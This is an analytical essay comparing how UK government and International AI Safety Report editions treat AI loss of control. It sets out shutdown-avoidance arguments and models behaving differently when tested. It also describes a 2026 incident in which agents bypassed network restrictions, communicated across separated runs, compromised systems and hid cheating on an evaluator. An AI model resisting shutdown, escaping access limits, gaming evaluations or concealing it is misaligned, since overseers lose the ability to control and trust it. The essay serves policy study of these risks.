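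There is still a reasonable case for keeping the scheme simple. A proper system-safety analysis requires a particular system with known users and a known purpose, and general-purpose AI has neither. Its uses are "often not predefined and only lightly restricted", as Bengio noted in 2024, and no international panel could study every hospital, bank and power station that might adopt it. Ministers also need categories they can remember, and keeping the same three headings makes it easier to compare findings from year to year. Bengio and colleagues claim only that their categories offer a structured way to analyse how harm comes about.

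Bengio and colleagues have also moved some way towards the view of Dobbe, whom the 2026 edition lists among its informal reviewers. The edition has a new section on societal resilience, meaning institutions' ability to withstand shocks and recover from them. In it, they write that risks emerge from a model's interactions with people, organisations and other technologies as well as from the model itself. They discuss measures such as offline backups and keeping a person involved in important decisions, but admit there is little evidence yet on how well such measures work for AI.

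The simple scheme is adequate for organising a report, but it would be a poor guide for investigating an accident or assigning blame. Dobbe's critique also counts against the view that only power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe. If serious accidents can happen when every component works as designed, a disaster may not even require an AI system to malfunction.

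## How much weight the documents give to AI that seeks power

The UK government's discussion paper and the two full editions of the International AI Safety Report discuss AI that seeks power as one possible cause of loss of control, which is itself one risk among several. None of the three dismisses AI that seeks power or presents it as the main danger. The Bletchley Declaration contains only a phrase about "issues of control", which is too little to include in the comparison.

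### What would have to happen

In 2023 the UK government named two factors that could lead to a loss of control. People might hand over important decisions to AI until they could not easily take them back, or AI systems might seek influence. Handing over decisions would make it easier for AI to gain influence, since a system that already ran much of the economy would have less influence left to acquire.

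The handover could happen without anyone planning it. Organisations adopt AI because it is cheaper than people or works at least as well, and many users trust it too much. In a Deloitte survey that the government cited, 43% of people who had used generative AI believed that its answers were always factually correct. Once production depends on AI systems, bringing people back becomes expensive and perhaps risky, and society could drift away from its own long-term interests. The government compared this to climate change, which is hard to stop even though many people can see it happening.

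According to the government, an AI system could actively reduce human control only if it was disposed to do so and capable of succeeding when people took countermeasures. Early signs of the capability already existed. In one online study, 1,500 people wrote about a topic with the help of a language model that favoured one opinion, and afterwards they agreed with that opinion considerably more often. In 2023, the government still judged such capabilities too weak to pose significant risks.

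The 2025 International AI Safety Report described the handover, or passive loss of control, only briefly. It devoted the rest of the section to active loss of control, because most discussion of the subject concerned that. It listed ten capabilities that might let a system undermine control, including deception, persuasion and the ability to develop better AI. Experts did not know which combination, if any, would be enough.

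Bengio and colleagues added a third factor in 2026, the deployment environment. A system would need the capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and an environment that gives it the opportunity. The environment includes how critical the connected systems are, what the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do. For example, a model that only answers customers' questions has less chance to copy itself than the same model with access to cloud computing.

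Bengio had made this point in passing a year earlier. Treating it as a factor is useful because a developer who cannot verify how a model is inclined to behave can still limit what it can access. But Bengio and colleagues warn that companies may face pressure to relax such limits when they take time or cost money.

The 2026 section mentions passive loss of control only in a footnote, although in 2023 it was the first of the UK government's two factors.

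### Why a system might resist its overseers

Section 2.2.3 of the 2025 report has the fullest account of why an AI system might seek power. Bengio explained that most goals are harder to achieve reliably under an overseer, who might interfere. He borrowed another researcher's example of a system whose only goal is to fetch coffee. This system would have a reason to make itself difficult to switch off, since it cannot fetch coffee once it is off.

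Several papers put this idea into mathematical form. In a simplified version, a system can end up in any of ten outcomes. One is being switched off, and the system can reach the other nine only if it stays on. Its goal is a random ranking of the ten outcomes, with every ranking equally likely. Being switched off ranks first in one case out of ten. In the other nine, the system does better by staying on, so it has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off. With a thousand outcomes, it has that reason in 999 cases out of a thousand.

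Bengio saw two serious limits to such models. Some key models assume, for simplicity, that every way of generalising from training is equally likely, which corresponds to the random ranking in the toy version. In real training, however, developers reward some behaviours and penalise others, and if they managed to instil a strong tendency to stop when asked, the figure of nine in ten would no longer apply. The models also assume that a system has goals, but researchers do not understand well what it means for general-purpose AI to have goals, and they cannot observe those goals directly.

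He therefore concluded that the results do not directly imply that such behaviour is likely in practice. They support the claim that if training gives a sufficiently capable system the wrong goals, those goals will disproportionately favour undermining control. The disagreement is then about how often training gives systems the wrong goals, and whether this will happen more or less often as systems improve.

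The evidence on how well human feedback improves AI behaviour was mixed in 2025. In one study, people with little time gave a system feedback on its summaries, and the system learned to write summaries that were more convincing but false, some with invented quotations. People will probably find it harder to judge a system's work as tasks get more complex. But feedback had greatly reduced some kinds of bad behaviour, such as offensive answers, and researchers were developing AI tools to help people give better feedback.

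More training examples usually help, but Bengio described a case in which they might not. A dog that gets scolded for jumping on the sofa may learn to stay off it only when its owner is at home. An AI system that could tell when people were watching might likewise learn to behave well only then. In 2025 there was little evidence on how likely this was. A year later, Bengio and colleagues reported that models regularly recognised when they were being tested, and that some gave different answers when they did. This makes good test results less reassuring, though it does not prove that a model will misbehave outside tests.

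### How likely, and how bad

None of the three passages gives a probability. In 2023 the UK government reported that many experts thought the likelihood very low and that many others saw a real possibility of permanent and catastrophic loss of control. It ended by calling the risk "hypothetical and hotly disputed".

In 2025 Bengio described three groups of experts. Some considered loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and others thought it had a modest likelihood but deserved attention because it could be so severe. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues described only those who find such scenarios implausible and those who think them likely enough to merit attention, with no separate group for experts who consider loss of control likely. This may only be tighter wording, so it would be a mistake to read it as a change of mind.

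The closest thing to an estimate is conditional. Bengio wrote in 2025 that systems would probably not gain the necessary capabilities within several years unless AI progress was extremely rapid, in which case nobody could rule it out. The 2026 edition includes forecasts developed with the Forecasting Research Institute, but they are about what AI will be able to do.

There is good reason to leave out a number, since an average of "implausible" and "likely" would represent almost nobody's opinion and there are no past cases from which to calculate a rate. But without a number, readers cannot compare loss of control with, say, a biological attack, and they are likely to rely on whatever they already believed.

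The language about severity became more explicit. The UK government's passage mentions extinction only in a footnote quoting a 2023 public statement by AI scientists and company heads. Both full editions of the later report mention it in the main text, as an outcome that some experts take seriously. The reasoning about extinction is much less developed than the reasoning about overseers. Bengio compared the risk to the way human control over the environment has threatened other species, and acknowledged that researchers had described the paths from loss of control to catastrophe only "in broad strokes".

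Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found no agreed definition of "loss of control" and proposed a scale from minor deviations to human extinction.

### How much space the subject gets

The contents pages of the two full editions give a rough measure of emphasis. The percentages here are shares of the pages on risks.

| Topic | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 26 pages (27%) | 26 pages (51%) |
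| Loss of control | 10 pages (11%) | 8 pages (16%) |
| Other malfunctions | 12 pages (13%) | 5 pages (10%) |
| Systemic risks | 39 pages (41%) | 12 pages (24%) |
| Open-weight models | 8 pages (8%) | In the chapter on risk management |
| All risks | 95 pages | 51 pages |

The share of pages on loss of control rose from about a tenth to nearly a sixth, even though the section became shorter, because Bengio and colleagues dropped many other topics, such as privacy and copyright. The same cuts raised the share on malicious use far more, and in 2026 malicious use took up more than three times as much space as loss of control.

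Page counts are a crude measure of emphasis. The two editions have different layouts, and a topic may take more pages because it is complicated rather than because it is important. Some of the pages on loss of control are about people who deliberately instruct a system to resist control. Even so, judging by the page counts, the report does not seem to be mainly about runaway AI.

### Evidence since December 2025

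Bengio and colleagues found that current systems lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control. Agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, but they failed on longer ones, lost track of their progress and often could not adapt to surprises. Models had undermined oversight in laboratory settings, though their attempts usually failed in basic ways or were detected. Loss of control would require a system to combine several capabilities over long periods in the real world, which was "beyond current systems".

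That finding quickly became dated. Bengio and colleagues cited research that found the length of task an agent could manage had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The UN panel's preliminary report of July 2026 puts the doubling time at four to seven months, according to Business Standard. The panel expected agents to soon complete tasks that take human programmers days or weeks, according to Global Issues' *‘The science is here’: UN chief welcomes first global AI assessment* (2026). The panel also warned that there was no scientific guarantee that agents would follow their instructions, and that evidence of violations was accumulating.

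Much of the newer evidence on behaviour comes from the Hugging Face incident of summer 2026. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* describes what happened between May and July, during OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations. Without a human directing the individual steps, agents got around network restrictions, communicated between runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate, and compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. They also cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it.

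Much of the combination that was "beyond current systems" in February had therefore appeared by July. The behaviour also fits the coffee argument fairly well, because agents that cheat an evaluator may only be pursuing a good score, and extra access can help them get one.

But OpenAI was training and testing these agents on cybersecurity, so breaking into systems was close to their assigned work. An agent built to handle invoices might never have tried it. People also stopped the activity, so the incident provides little evidence that agents could survive a determined effort to shut them down. On the scale that Stix and colleagues propose, it would probably count as a deviation, their term for an event that causes some harm but is relatively easy to contain.

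In *AI Is at a Turning Point*, Bengio (2026) called recent cybersecurity incidents "a real-world preview" of losing control of AI. He was writing as an individual, and the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which he co-chairs, was more guarded. The panel said that stopping the agents in these incidents does not guarantee that people could stop more capable ones. It did not predict that people would fail, or estimate how likely severe loss of control is or when it might happen.

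### Too much weight, or too little?

Some critics think that official bodies now pay too much attention to misaligned AI. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that the UN's AI panel should have treated the breach as a failure of corporate oversight, rather than mainly as a failure to align a model. They say the panel neglected well-tested rules on corporate liability and turned a company's misbehaviour into "a technical mystery requiring computational fixes".

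They have a point about responsibility. OpenAI decided how to train its agents and what environment to run them in, and the word "misaligned" can draw attention away from those decisions, much as "malfunction" can in a hospital accident. However, the panel identified neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson, and it reviewed practices from other industries, such as incident reporting and independent scrutiny.

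Liability would also solve only part of the problem. A large fine would give OpenAI a strong reason to prevent another breach, but its engineers would still need to learn how to train agents that respect restrictions, which the UK government described in 2023 as an unsolved research problem. Bengio and colleagues also list liability for the actions of AI agents as a difficult question for policymakers, particularly when several agents interact and it is hard to tell how a failure occurred. Liability works mainly after the harm, so it offers little protection against a disaster too large for any company to pay for.

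Other sceptics doubt the severe scenarios altogether. According to Bengio and colleagues, some experts argue that AI will never develop the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The events of 2026 weaken the first argument somewhat, since several of those capabilities have now appeared together outside the laboratory. They weaken the second less, because people did stop the agents, though only after the agents had got into another company's systems. Eight pages will seem too many to anyone who accepts either argument, but may seem far too few to anyone who believes extinction is a real possibility. The documents cannot settle that dispute because they don't say how probable these scenarios are.

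The opposite complaint is that gradual, passive loss of control gets too little attention. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2025 paper by Kulveit and colleagues on what supporters of the idea call gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues argue that ordinary incentives could lead the economy, culture and the state to each stop serving human preferences, until people could no longer influence what happens to them. For example, a government that collected most of its taxes from companies run by AI would have less reason to care whether its citizens were healthy, educated or content, even if every AI system involved did just what its owner asked.

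Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, so people can lose control without any AI system gaining it. They say systems far below superhuman intelligence could disrupt human life enough to cause this loss.

The 2026 edition offers little evidence that a state would stop serving its citizens. The main findings in its section on human autonomy concern individuals. In one experiment with 2,784 participants, for example, people were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. This helps explain how oversight could weaken one person at a time.

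One defence of giving passive loss of control less weight is that there was little research to report. Bengio noted in 2025 that it had received "particularly limited study", and Stix and colleagues left human disempowerment out of their review because it was so uncertain. Another defence is that a slow process should give people time to notice and change course. The UK government's comparison with climate change is a fair reply to this second argument, since people may notice a problem for decades and still fail to act together.

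The shortage of research is a weaker excuse for the 2026 edition, because Bengio and colleagues chose to focus on the areas scientists understand least. By that standard, passive loss of control deserved more than a footnote and a partial discussion elsewhere.
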